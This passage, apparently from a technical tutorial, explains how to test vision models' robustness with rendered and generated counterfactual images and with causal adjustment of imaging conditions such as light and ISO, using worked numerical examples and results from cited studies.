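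PUG: Animals can also be used to test how the choice of training images affects accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds was 80% accurate on the other 14, but it did much worse when trained on only 30. Surprisingly, including some of the animals on every background during training lowered accuracy for the rest. The network may have learned to associate the extra backgrounds with those few animals, as in the misleading datasets described earlier.

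### When a rendered effect holds for real images

A model may find rendered images harder than photographs for reasons unrelated to the factor under test. Leclerc and colleagues' 3D mug, shown on a plain white background, already reduced ResNet-18 to 13.4% accuracy, compared with 42% for real mugs in ImageNet. Such a gap doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. Write $A_{\text{real}}(v)$ and $A_{\text{ren}}(v)$ for a model's accuracy on real and rendered images with the factor set to $v$, and $g(v)=A_{\text{real}}(v)-A_{\text{ren}}(v)$ for the gap. The real effect of changing the factor from $v$ to $\tilde v$ minus the rendered effect is

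$$g(\tilde v)-g(v)$$

If the gap between rendered and real accuracy is the same at both settings, it cancels when the settings are compared. Suppose a model scores 60% on rendered scenes in bright light and 50% in dim light. If it scores 80% and 70% on real scenes, dimming the light lowers accuracy by 10 points in both cases. If it scores only 60% on real scenes in dim light, the true drop is 20 points, and the rendered test measures half of it. Very low starting accuracy is also a problem, since the mug's 13.4% can't fall by 20 points.

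Leclerc and colleagues checked their renderings in a real room. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated them with physical objects, using a phone app to match the camera's position. The classifier was either right on both versions of a scene or wrong on both 85% of the time. Because half the rendered scenes were failures, a classifier that was always right in the real room would have produced only 50% agreement. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as hammers and drills, probably because reflections are hard to model.

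This is good evidence that many of the failures are real, but weaker evidence about the size of an effect. If every disagreement were in the same direction, real accuracy in these scenes could be 35% or 65% instead of 50%. The test also used only one room and one classifier.

The gap between results on rendered and real images can also vary between models. *PoseBench* (2026) tested whether features from 31 versions of vision models, across ten families, reveal an object's pose in rendered and real images. Performance on real images varied substantially by family. A rendered test could therefore rank two models wrongly even if it estimated the effect roughly correctly for one of them.

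Some newer simulators tie their settings to measurable quantities. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered people outdoors with a virtual security camera and asked vision-language models whether a person was visible. They chose distances of 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres to match a British standard that specifies how many pixels per metre a human observer needs for various tasks. They also varied the time of day and the viewing angle.

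| Model | Accuracy at 5.4 m | Accuracy at 10.8 m | Accuracy at 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x, an object detector | 73.9% | 65.4% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 77.9% | 69.6% |
| InternVL3-1B | 87.8% | 85.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 87.1% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| SmolVLM2-256M | 10.0% | 13.5% | 22.7% |

Distance lowered some models' accuracy far more than others', and model size did not reliably predict how much. The smallest model's accuracy rose with distance, possibly because of the labels. For night scenes, the correct answer depends on whether a human could make out the person, which Yee and colleagues predicted from 2,000 human judgements. The label therefore depends on the image, and moving the camera away can change the correct answer from "yes" to "no", so a model that nearly always answers "no" would appear to improve. The table thus mixes the effect of distance on the model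 with its effect on the labels. Reporting accuracy separately for people a human could and could not make out would help separate the two.

The test has no matching real photographs. The models it evaluates have at most about eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the largest current models.

A robot's action changes what its camera sees next, so the causal graph needs separate variables for each moment, as it does for automatic exposure in video. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models in about 196,000 simulated episodes, disturbing what they could see while they worked. The models often succeeded even when something hid much of an object, but they did much worse when the disturbance affected the area where the robot was handling the object, or when objects were not in their familiar places.

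The researchers added 200 trials with a real robot arm. Searching thousands of conditions in a simulator and then testing a few physically is sensible, but small physical tests can confirm only large effects. If a team divided 200 trials equally among ten conditions, and the robot succeeded about half the time, the difference in success rate between two conditions would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

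## Making counterfactual test images with generative models

A renderer can show one scene in two kinds of light, but someone has to model the scene in 3D first. Generative models, which learn to produce images from examples, can attempt to change the light in an existing photograph. With a dusk version of each daylight photograph, a tester could compare a vision model's predictions on the same scene, as with paired renderings. The tester could then see which scenes became harder and look for something they have in common, which a separate set of dusk photographs wouldn't allow. But the comparison depends on how accurately the generative model made the dusk versions.

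### Three steps on one digit

Morpho-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, give the equations for stroke thickness $T$ and brightness $B$:

$$T = 0.5 + U_T, \qquad B = 64 + 191\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.5\,U_B + 2T - 5)$$

Here $\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, and $U_B$ follows a standard normal distribution. The image depends on the thickness, the brightness, which digit it is, and a noise term $U_X$ that covers the slant and other details of the handwriting. Take a digit with $T=2.5$ and $B=182.9$. Three steps give the image that it would have been with a thickness of 1.5:

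1. Infer the noise (abduction). The equations give $U_T=2$ and $U_B=1$, so this digit is brighter than most of its thickness. $U_X$ comes from the image itself.
2. Change the variable (action). Replace the equation for thickness with $T=1.5$.
3. Regenerate the effects (prediction). With $U_B$ still at 1, the brightness becomes $64+191\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(-1.5)=98.8$. Then draw the digit with the new thickness and brightness and the old $U_X$.

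A typical digit of thickness 1.5 has a brightness of about 87. The counterfactual digit is brighter because the original was also brighter than usual.

An edit that changes only the thickness would leave the brightness at 182.9. For a digit this thin, that requires $U_B=5$, and only about one thin digit in 3.5 million is that bright or brighter. A classifier might fail on the edited image because this combination of thickness and brightness is so unusual. The edit can still measure the direct effect of thickness, but it doesn't show what would happen if people wrote with thinner pens.

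### How deep structural causal models learn the steps

Nobody has such equations for photographs. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) keep the causal graph but learn each mechanism from data with a neural network. For simple attributes such as thickness and brightness, they use normalising flows, which are invertible functions that can turn noise into a brightness value and recover the noise from that value.

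An image has too much detail for this to be practical, so they use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses the image $x$ and its parents $\mathrm{pa}$ into a short code $z$. Its decoder turns $z$ and the parents into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every pixel. Whatever the decoder fails to reproduce becomes leftover noise, which the counterfactual image $x^*$ reuses with the new parents $\mathrm{pa}^*$:

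$$\varepsilon = \frac{x-\mu(z,\mathrm{pa})}{\sigma(z,\mathrm{pa})}, \qquad x^* = \mu(z,\mathrm{pa}^*) + \sigma(z,\mathrm{pa}^*)\,\varepsilon$$

For example, if a pixel has the value 0.70 and the decoder gives a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, then $\varepsilon=2$. If the new parents lower the mean to 0.30, the new pixel is $0.30+0.05\times2=0.40$.

Later versions use a hierarchical VAE, which has codes at several levels of detail, or a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. All versions assume that the graph is correct, that no confounder is missing and that the noise can be recovered from the data. When Pawlowski and colleagues left out the arrow from thickness to brightness, their model changed the thickness of digits but not their brightness, like the edit that changes thickness alone.

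### Three soundness checks

Testers rarely have the true counterfactual image to compare with a generated one. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) therefore checks properties that any correct counterfactual must have. Let $\hat f(x,\mathrm{pa},\mathrm{pa}^*)$ be the model's counterfactual for image $x$ when its parents change from $\mathrm{pa}$ to $\mathrm{pa}^*$, and let $d$ be a distance.

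Composition requires that changing nothing leaves the image as it was. The check applies this empty change $m$ times and measures the damage:

$$\text{composition}^{(m)} = d\big(x,\ \hat f^{(m)}(x,\mathrm{pa},\mathrm{pa})\big)$$

Reversibility requires that changing a variable and then changing it back restores the original. With $\hat p(x) = \hat f\big(\hat f(x,\mathrm{pa},\mathrm{pa}^*),\mathrm{pa}^*,\mathrm{pa}\big)$ for one such round trip,

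$$\text{reversibility}^{(m)} = d\big(x,\ \hat p^{(m)}(x)\big)$$

This check applies only if the true mechanism is invertible. Many scenes could have produced the same black frame, so we can't expect brightening it to restore the original scene.

Effectiveness requires that the changed variable really takes its new value. A separate predictor $\widehat{\mathrm{Pa}}_k$ reads parent $k$ from the counterfactual image, where $\hat f_k$ is a change to that parent alone:

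$$\text{effectiveness}_k = d_k\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Pa}}_k(\hat f_k(x,\mathrm{pa}_k,\mathrm{pa}_k^*)),\ \mathrm{pa}_k^*\big)$$

A model can do very well on some of these checks and still be useless. Monteiro and colleagues tested a model that always returns the original image. It scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but the predictor found the requested new digit only 10.5% of the time. A VAE that generated a new digit without using the original reached 97.1% on the same test but did badly on the other two. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the checks can identify the best model only if one model scores highest on all three.

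This trade-off is milder in good models. Monteiro and colleagues used a hierarchical VAE with 42 codes on photographs of faces. When they carried over all 42 codes, requests for a smile or no smile had an F1 score of 0.848 (1 is perfect), and the composition error was 3.7. When they carried over only eight, the F1 score rose to 0.933, but the composition error rose to 20.9 because the result looked less like the original person.

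### Results across model families

Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, compared three families of models on Morpho-MNIST, faces and brain scans. They left out reversibility because not every change can be undone, and added measures of realism and of how little else changed. The hierarchical VAE did best on most measures:

| Measure | VAE | Hierarchical VAE | GAN |
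|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: composition error after one empty change | 2.60 | 0.44 | 3.81 |
| Digits: composition error after ten | 7.70 | 1.55 | 11.70 |
| Digits: error in brightness after changing thickness | 3.15 | 1.99 | 9.43 |
| Digits: new digit recognised after changing the digit | 77.5% | 97.2% | 45.1% |
| Faces: perceptual composition error | 0.295 | 0.063 | 0.290 |
| Brain scans: error in ventricle volume after changing it | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

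The face results in the table come from a graph with two attributes, smiling and eyeglasses. A graph with age, gender, beard and baldness was harder. After a change to the beard, the best model reached an F1 score of only 0.441. The predictor used to measure the attribute scored 0.972 on real photographs, so the low score was probably due to the generator. The score for baldness, 0.611, is harder to interpret because its predictor reached only 0.721 on real photographs.

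At first, the hierarchical VAE failed to change the requested attributes in images of faces. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem, which arises because a model can reproduce its training images well without using the attributes. Melistas and colleagues applied that paper's remedy, which is to train the model further, using classifiers to check whether the attribute has changed. However, this produced unrealistic artefacts when they increased the image width from 64 to 256 pixels. That seriously limits the method's use in testing, since most vision models take images at least 224 pixels across.

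These results are from 2024, and the field has since moved towards diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. In a preliminary trial, Melistas and colleagues found that a diffusion model had a composition error of 18.0 on digits, far worse than the other model families, and attributed this partly to their own design choices. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) develops diffusion models for the three-step procedure and evaluates them with all three soundness checks. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) studies guidance, a technique that strengthens the requested attributes during generation. It reports effectiveness and reversibility but calls composition ill-defined under guidance, presumably because guidance can alter an image even when it already has the requested attributes.

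### Measuring a concept's effect on a classifier

Goyal and colleagues used generated pairs to explain what a classifier relies on. Their causal concept effect is the average change in the classifier's output $f$ when a concept $C$, such as the colour red, is present instead of absent in the image $X$:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C=0)]$$

They tested this on pictures for which they could make the true counterfactual. In one set, each picture contained a bar, and the classifier had to say whether it was horizontal or vertical. In another, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They varied how closely the colour or the object was associated with the class, then used a VAE to estimate the effect in two ways, by generating new scenes, each both with and without the concept, and by editing existing pictures. The last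 column below simply compares pictures that have the concept with pictures that don't.

| Concept, and its share in each class | True effect | Invented pairs | Edited pictures | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar: 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red bar: 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Red bar: 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object: 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
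| Pasted object: 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored colour, but the simple comparison gave colour an effect of 0.21 because red bars were more often horizontal. The invented pairs gave estimates close to the true effect in every row. Editing existing pictures, as a tester with a collection of photographs would want to do, missed about half of the effect in the rows with the strongest associations and nearly all of it in the second row. Goyal and colleagues don't explain the difference. The code inferred from a red bar may still contain some of the colour, so the edit doesn't fully remove it.

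### Training on recombined images

Other researchers use generated images to make a classifier more robust. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, divide a picture into three mechanisms that produce the object's shape, its texture and the background. A fixed formula then combines them. If the mask $m$ is 1 inside the object's shape and 0 outside it, $t$ is the texture and $b$ is the background, the picture is

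$$x = m \odot t + (1-m) \odot b$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each mechanism receives its own class label, so the network can draw a mushroom's shape with a barrel's texture in front of a whale's usual background. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, there are a billion such combinations. A classifier trained to name the shape in these pictures can't get the answer from the texture or background, because their labels are random.

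This worked very well on digits whose colours or textures matched the class in training but not in the test. On the hardest version, which used textures from wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 10.1%, no better than guessing, to 85.7%. Adding generated digits without recombination gave only 10.4%.

The gains on photographs were smaller. Sauer and Geiger used two test sets that place objects on new backgrounds, one with backgrounds typical of the object's class and one with random backgrounds. Training on recombined images reduced the gap in accuracy between them from 7.3 to 3.3 points. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, from 78.9% to 80.1%, and the remaining 2.8 points of the reduction came from lower accuracy on typical backgrounds. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 76.1% to 74.0%. The method needs pictures with one main object and a clear background, which rules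 out most medical scans.

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha et al., 2020) uses BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Its causal graph has a hidden confounder that affects both the label and nuisance factors such as background and viewpoint. Ladles, for example, often appear with a hand, and sampling more images from the generator would reproduce this association. The method instead shifts the generator's internal features by random amounts along 60 directions, many of which change things like viewpoint or background, with the same distribution of shifts for every class. In the graph, this removes the arrow from the confounder to those nuisance factors, but not to any factor that the 60 directions don't change.

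They reported that a ResNet-152 reached 39.4% accuracy on ObjectNet, the test with randomized backgrounds and viewpoints, over nine points above the published 30.0%. Most of that gain came from ordinary augmentation. Rotating the training images and changing their colours raised accuracy to 37.4% without any generated images. The generated images added about two points, some of which may come from 40 extra rounds of training that the ordinary model didn't receive. Mixup, a much simpler method that blends pairs of training images, reached 38.6% with the same augmentation and the same extra training.

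The results on common corruptions were stronger. ResNet-152's mean corruption error fell from 69.3% to 61.7%, although its training included none of those corruptions, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by one percentage point. All these figures are now dated, because newer models have improved so much on ObjectNet without such training. Generated pairs may therefore remain useful for testing longer than for training.

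### Tests made by editing with words

Deep structural causal models need a labelled value for every variable in the graph, whereas text-guided editors need only a sentence and produce detailed pictures of almost any subject. LANCE, a testing method from 2023, writes a caption for a photograph, has a language model change one part of it, such as "grass" to "snow" in a caption of a dog on grass, and edits the photograph to match. Dataset Interfaces, from the same year, learns a code for each class in a dataset and then generates pictures of that class in conditions that the tester describes. Because these pictures are new scenes rather than edited versions of existing photographs, a tester can use them to find that a model does badly in snow, but not which of its answers on the existing photographs would have changed.

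Melistas and colleagues point out that editors of this kind don't explicitly represent how the variables affect one another. In their illustration, an edit without a causal graph turns a bearded man into a woman with a beard, and an old bald man into a young bald one. An edit to "at night" could similarly darken a street without turning on the lamps or adding image noise. The editor may also change things it wasn't asked to change. If snow appeared mostly with huskies in its training images, a request for snow could make a beagle look more like a husky. If a classifier then labelled the image "husky", it would be blamed for an error the editor caused.

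For a nuisance such as the background, a narrow edit is often what the tester wants. Before generating images, it helps to write down which variables should respond to the change and which should stay fixed. For example, "night, with the street lamps on and a high ISO" is a better request than "night" if the aim is to predict how a camera will perform after dark.

### Different counterfactuals from the same images

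Even perfect images and a correct causal graph don't determine a counterfactual. Suppose half of all handwritten digits lean left and half lean right, whether the strokes are thin or thick. One model might thicken a thin digit and keep its lean, while another thickens it and reverses its lean. Both produce thick digits that lean each way half the time, as they should, so no collection of images could show which model is correct. Monteiro and colleagues regard this problem as unavoidable in general for flexible generative models.

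The soundness checks don't catch the model that reverses the lean, because it leaves the image unchanged when no change is requested, restores the lean when a change is undone, and gives every digit the requested thickness. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of composition, in which several changes made in different orders should lead to the same image. A model that reverses the lean at every change would fail this test, since thickening a digit in two steps would restore the lean and doing it in one step would not. A model that reverses the lean only when the thickness crosses a certain value would still pass.

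Because of this, average effects from generated twins are safer than lists of individual failures. Suppose a classifier fails only on thick digits that lean right. Under both models, its accuracy falls from 100% on thin digits to 50% on thick ones, so the average effect is the same. But the models give opposite results for every individual digit, because thickening makes the right-leaning digits fail under one model and the left-leaning ones fail under the other.

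Biased training images are a more serious problem, because they can distort the average too. Monteiro and colleagues gave each digit its own typical hue and trained a VAE on the result. They then asked it to change the digit but keep the hue:

| Training images | New digit recognised | Error in hue (% of the colour range) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue unrelated to digit | 98.7% | 1.3 |
| Hue tied to digit | 97.1% | 10.7 |
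| Hue tied to digit, resampled | 96.9% | 6.4 |
| Hue tied to digit, except for 1% of images | 96.6% | 8.5 |
| The same with 1% exceptions, resampled | 99.1% | 2.3 |

Checking only whether the digit had changed would hardly have revealed the bias, since success fell by less than two points. The hue changed along with the digit, so a classifier's response to the new image would have reflected both changes. Resampling the training images to make digit and hue unrelated solved most of the problem when 1% of the images had a random hue. It helped much less without those exceptions, because some combinations had no examples to resample. A few photographs of rare combinations can therefore improve a generator as well as a classifier.

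The predictors used to measure effectiveness can have the same bias. When Monteiro and colleagues trained them on the images with 1% exceptions, their accuracy at recognising digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, and resampling raised it to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators changed only slightly, so biased predictors may be good enough for choosing between generators.

### Checking the twins before trusting them

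An empty edit, in which the generator reproduces a photograph with no intended change, is an easy way to check for errors that the generator itself causes. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the original photographs, 74% of the reproductions and 68% of the versions edited to show dusk. Six of the 12 lost points then come from the generator. Comparing the dusk versions with the reproductions instead of the originals removes that part of the error, as long as the generator damages both equally.

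People should also check that each edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Suppose 1,000 edits lower a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 68%, but reviewers find that 100 of them made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. If the classifier was right on 80 of those 100 originals and on none of their edits, then its correct answers on the other 900 pairs fell from 720 to 680, a drop of 4.4 percentage points instead of 12. Reviewers should not see the classifier's answers, since they may otherwise reject an edit because the classifier failed on it. Filtering the edits with another vision model is faster, but it could remove pictures that are hard for vision models in general.

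Reviewers can look for unwanted changes at the same time, such as a different breed of dog or a different lean. Goyal and colleagues add two tests that need no reviewers. The first changes the class, which should have a large effect on a good classifier. On coloured digits, they measured an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second adds a meaningless random label as a concept, which should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. Failing either test suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, though estimates that pass both could still be wrong.

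Estimates from one generator can also be compared with those from another. Goyal and colleagues estimated how much blonde hair affected a classifier that told men from women, using five training sets with different associations between hair colour and gender. Editing photographs with their VAE gave estimates within 0.01 of those from StarGAN, a different kind of generator. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because both sets of estimates came from editing existing pictures, a procedure that had missed much of the true effect in the tests with bars and pasted objects. Image pairs generated from scratch gave higher estimates for all five training sets, for instance 0.585 where StarGAN gave 0.523. A better comparison would use generators with different training images and different editing procedures, and add a few real photographs of the same scene before and after the change.

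## Measuring the effect of imaging conditions from ordinary photographs

Ordinary photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one condition, but an analyst can still use them to measure how much that condition affects a vision model's accuracy if the other conditions that matter were recorded. For example, to measure the effect of a high ISO, the analyst can compare high-ISO and low-ISO photographs taken in equal light, then average the differences over all light levels. The causal graph shows which conditions to hold equal.

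### The average causal effect

As before, let $M$ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average causal effect of changing an imaging factor $V$ from $v$ to $\tilde v$, written $\mathrm{ACE}_M(V: v \to \tilde v)$, is the model's accuracy if every photograph had $V=\tilde v$, minus its accuracy if every photograph had $V=v$. In both cases, the causes of $V$ keep their usual distribution, and any camera setting that depends on $V$ still responds to it. The effect can be zero even if the change alters many individual answers, as with the darkened road signs.

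A camera that chooses its own settings produces neither of these two collections. The effect is identifiable if the graph and the recorded variables are enough to calculate it anyway. The usual way to show this is the backdoor criterion, which requires an adjustment set $W$ that meets two conditions:

- No variable in $W$ is an effect of $V$.
- $W$ blocks every path between $V$ and $M$ that begins with an arrow into $V$.

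The adjustment formula then gives the accuracy under the intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid do(V=v)] = \sum_w P(W=w)\,\mathbb{E}[M \mid V=v, W=w]$$

The direct causes of $V$ always meet both conditions, so they are a safe choice if they were all recorded. For the camera that varies only its ISO, the adjustment set is the light $L$. Averaging $M$ over the locked-camera distribution from the first section, $P(L)\,P(X \mid L, I=i)$, gives the adjustment formula.

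### A worked example with light and ISO

Suppose 40% of photographs show dark scenes, and the camera uses a high ISO for 80% of the dark scenes and 10% of the bright ones.

| | Low ISO | High ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Bright scene | 54% of photographs; 92% accuracy | 6% of photographs; 88% accuracy |
| Dark scene | 8% of photographs; 75% accuracy | 32% of photographs; 70% accuracy |

Sorting the photographs by ISO gives an accuracy of $(0.06 \times 88 + 0.32 \times 70)/0.38 = 72.8\%$ at high ISO and $(0.54 \times 92 + 0.08 \times 75)/0.62 = 89.8\%$ at low ISO, a difference of 17.0 points. The adjustment formula gives a much smaller effect:

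$$do(\text{high ISO}):\quad 0.6 \times 88 + 0.4 \times 70 = 80.8\%$$

$$do(\text{low ISO}):\quad 0.6 \times 92 + 0.4 \times 75 = 85.2\%$$

Setting the ISO high therefore causes a 4.4-point drop. The other 12.6 points of the difference arise because the camera uses high ISO mostly in the dark.

The graph has no arrow into light, so the adjustment set for darkness is empty and comparing accuracy in bright and dark scenes gives the causal effect. Accuracy is $0.9 \times 92 + 0.1 \times 88 = 91.6\%$ in bright scenes and $0.2 \times 75 + 0.8 \times 70 = 71.0\%$ in dark ones, so darkness lowers accuracy by 20.6 points. With the ISO held fixed, darkness lowers accuracy by only 17 points at low ISO and 18 at high ISO.

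The difference arises because ISO is a mediator. Darkness makes the picture harder to read, and it also makes the camera raise the ISO, which lowers accuracy further. If scenes went dark but the camera still used high ISO for only 10% of them, accuracy would fall by 17.1 points to 74.5%. This is the direct effect of darkness, and the camera's response accounts for the other 3.5 points of the total 20.6-point loss. A city deciding whether to install street lamps needs the total effect. An engineer considering a better sensor also needs the direct effect, because darkness would still lower accuracy by about 17 points even if high ISO did no harm.

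Including ISO in the adjustment set for light would break the first condition, since ISO is an effect of light. The formula would then give 17.4 points, a weighted average of 17 and 18.

Adjustment also needs a lot of photographs. A collection of 1,000 would contain only 60 bright scenes at high ISO and 80 dark ones at low ISO, so the estimate of 4.4 points would have a standard error of about 3.4. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 11,600 photographs. If a photographer set the ISO high for a random half of the pictures, fewer than half as many photographs would be enough.

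If nobody had recorded the light, taking more photographs wouldn't separate its effect from that of ISO. Accuracies of 72.8% at high ISO and 89.8% at low ISO fit the table above, but they would also fit light having no effect and high ISO lowering accuracy by 17 points. A second method, front-door adjustment, can sometimes estimate a factor's effect despite an unrecorded common cause. It requires a recorded mediator that carries the factor's whole effect and that the common cause doesn't affect directly. The method doesn't work for ISO, because light directly affects the brightness and noise through which ISO acts.

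### The audit, step by step

Drenkow and colleagues built their robustness audit on these ideas. It measures the effect of each imaging factor in turn:

1. Draw the graph of the imaging factors. Add arrows from the image to the label and to the model's prediction, and from both of these to the performance measure $M$.
2. Choose the measure, such as whether a classifier's answer is correct.
3. Run the model once on every photograph and record $M$.
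4. Pick a factor $V$ and two values to compare, usually a normal value $v$ and a worse one $\tilde v$.
5. Use the graph to find an adjustment set $W$ for that factor.
6. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict $M$ from $V$ and $W$.
7. For each photograph, ask the forest for its prediction with $V=\tilde v$ and with $V=v$, keeping the recorded values $w$ of the adjustment variables. Average the differences over all the photographs.
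8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 for the other factors.

If $\hat\mu$ is the forest and $n$ the number of photographs, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ACE}}_M(V: v \to \tilde v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\hat\mu(w_j, \tilde v) - \hat\mu(w_j, v)\big]$$

In the worked example, a well-trained forest would predict a loss of 4 points for each bright photograph and 5 for each dark one, which again averages 4.4. The forest uses only the table of conditions and results, not the pixels, so it needs much less computation than the vision model.

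The adjustment set can leave out some of the factors that influence the condition being measured. Drenkow and colleagues list the sets for one of their simulated settings, which has five corruptions as its factors. Measuring the effect of blur requires no adjustment, measuring that of impulse noise requires adjusting for blur, and measuring that of shot noise requires adjusting for both blur and impulse noise. Measuring the effect of pixelation requires adjusting only for shot noise, because blur and impulse noise influence the severity of pixelation only through shot noise.

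### How close the estimates came

Drenkow and colleagues tested the audit on three classifiers, using the altered pictures from ten random graphs described earlier, and compared its estimates with the true effects. The average error was 0.76 points for ResNet-50, 0.79 for Swin-B and 0.91 for ConvNeXt-B. For comparison, ResNet-50's true effects averaged a loss of about nine points.

The full results that Drenkow and colleagues give for each graph show how the errors vary. The largest of the 150 was 2.9 points, for ConvNeXt-B and Gaussian noise. The table shows ResNet-50's results for one graph, as the change in accuracy from the first step of each corruption:

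| Corruption | Alone | True effect in the mix | Estimated effect in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | −14.1 | −27.2 | −26.2 |
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −12.4 | −12.1 |
| Gaussian noise | −16.7 | −5.9 | −5.1 |
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −3.9 | −4.1 |

The estimates correctly identify the two worst corruptions but reverse the order of the last two. Estimates of small effects are generally less reliable. In another setting, a change in brightness made almost no difference to ResNet-50, but the audit estimated a loss of 1.7 points.

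Impulse noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 12.4 points in this mix and 7.0 in another, far less than it did alone. A possible explanation, suggested in the first section, is that the other corruptions had already lowered accuracy. The full results allow a rough check. ResNet-50 was right on 76.1% of the clean pictures, and the noise alone removed 38% of those correct answers. Its average accuracy was 33.4% in this mix and 39.8% in the other. Accuracy without impulse noise must have been somewhat higher than these averages, so losing 38% of the correct answers would have lowered accuracy by at least 12.8 points in this mix and 15.2 in the other.

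By that measure, lower starting accuracy could explain most of the difference in this mix. In the other mix, impulse noise did less than half the expected damage. Pixelation came after the impulse noise there and may have averaged some of it away. Impulse noise also influenced how much shot noise the program added, which could have made its total effect smaller or larger.

However, the conclusion depends on the scale. Impulse noise alone divides the odds of a correct answer by 3.6. The same change in odds would have lowered accuracy by roughly 21 points in this mix and 24 in the other, so lower starting accuracy explains much less on the odds scale.

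Starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because lowering the contrast reduced accuracy almost twice as much when combined with other corruptions as it did alone. Noise may hide more in a low-contrast picture, or lower contrast may have led to more severe settings of the other corruptions.

### Results for other vision tasks

In their audit of the six object-centric models, Drenkow and colleagues estimated the effects of camera settings as well as lighting. The table gives each model's average overlap score (mIoU) and the estimated change in it from each factor, in points:

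| | GNM | SPAIR | IODINE | SPACE | GENESISv2 | EfficientMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 57.8 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 36.1 | 27.4 | 17.6 |
| Effect of lighting | 12.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 12.4 | −6.7 | −8.9 |
| Effect of exposure | 1.2 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 1.7 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Effect of F-stop | 2.3 | 2.8 | −0.44 | −1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Effect of render cycles | −0.49 | 1.6 | 0.45 | −1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

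Lighting had the largest effect on every model. Drenkow and colleagues count a large effect in either direction as a lack of robustness, so they consider SPAIR more robust than GNM. But GNM's effect was positive, meaning that the change in lighting raised its score, and a user is unlikely to object to that. IODINE was barely sensitive to any of the factors but scored about 15 points lower than the two best models, so someone choosing between models would need to see both the effects and the average score.

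A preprint of the paper includes an audit of three networks for optical flow, the task of estimating how each part of a picture moves between video frames. Drenkow and colleagues found that the effects were almost the same across networks but differed greatly between factors. The change in F-stop increased the error by about 58 in all three networks, although their average error was only about 10. An effect this large probably comes from uncommon settings, for which the forest has few examples.

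### When the graph or the records are wrong

Drenkow and colleagues repeated the classifier audits with incorrect graphs, deleting or adding up to four arrows at random. Deleting four increased the average error by 0.38 to 0.44 points, depending on the classifier. Adding arrows increased it by at most 0.04. The largest increase for a single graph was 1.6 points, for ConvNeXt-B with four arrows missing.

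Extra arrows do little harm because they usually add only an unnecessary variable to the adjustment set. The rule against loops also prevents an added arrow from turning an effect of the factor into one of its causes. Missing arrows are riskier because they can remove a confounder from the adjustment set.

The small increase offers only limited reassurance. A random graph of this kind has only five arrows between factors on average, so deleting four removes most of the adjustment. If the estimates hardly change, the factors were probably only weakly confounded, and a simple comparison might have been nearly as accurate. Comparing these estimates with unadjusted ones would show how much the adjustment helped. In the worked example, by contrast, deleting just the arrow from light to ISO raises the estimated drop due to high ISO from 4.4 points to 17.0.

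The wrong-arrow test also left the data intact. Every factor was on record with its exact value, and 50,000 pictures cover the 243 combinations of five corruptions at three severities with about 200 pictures each on average. Real collections can fall short in several ways. The table shows what this could do to the worked example, where the true cost of high ISO is 4.4 points:

| Problem | Estimated cost of high ISO |
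|---|---|
| The light reading is wrong for a random 10% of photographs | 11.1 points |
| Nobody recorded which phones have a poor lens | 8.4 points |
| The camera never uses low ISO in the dark | Between 2.4 and 11.2 points |

Adjusting for a reading that is 90% correct removes slightly less than half of the confounding, because wrong readings put some bright photographs in the "dark" group. Most of those photographs have a low ISO and high accuracy, so low ISO appears to help in the dark much more than it does.

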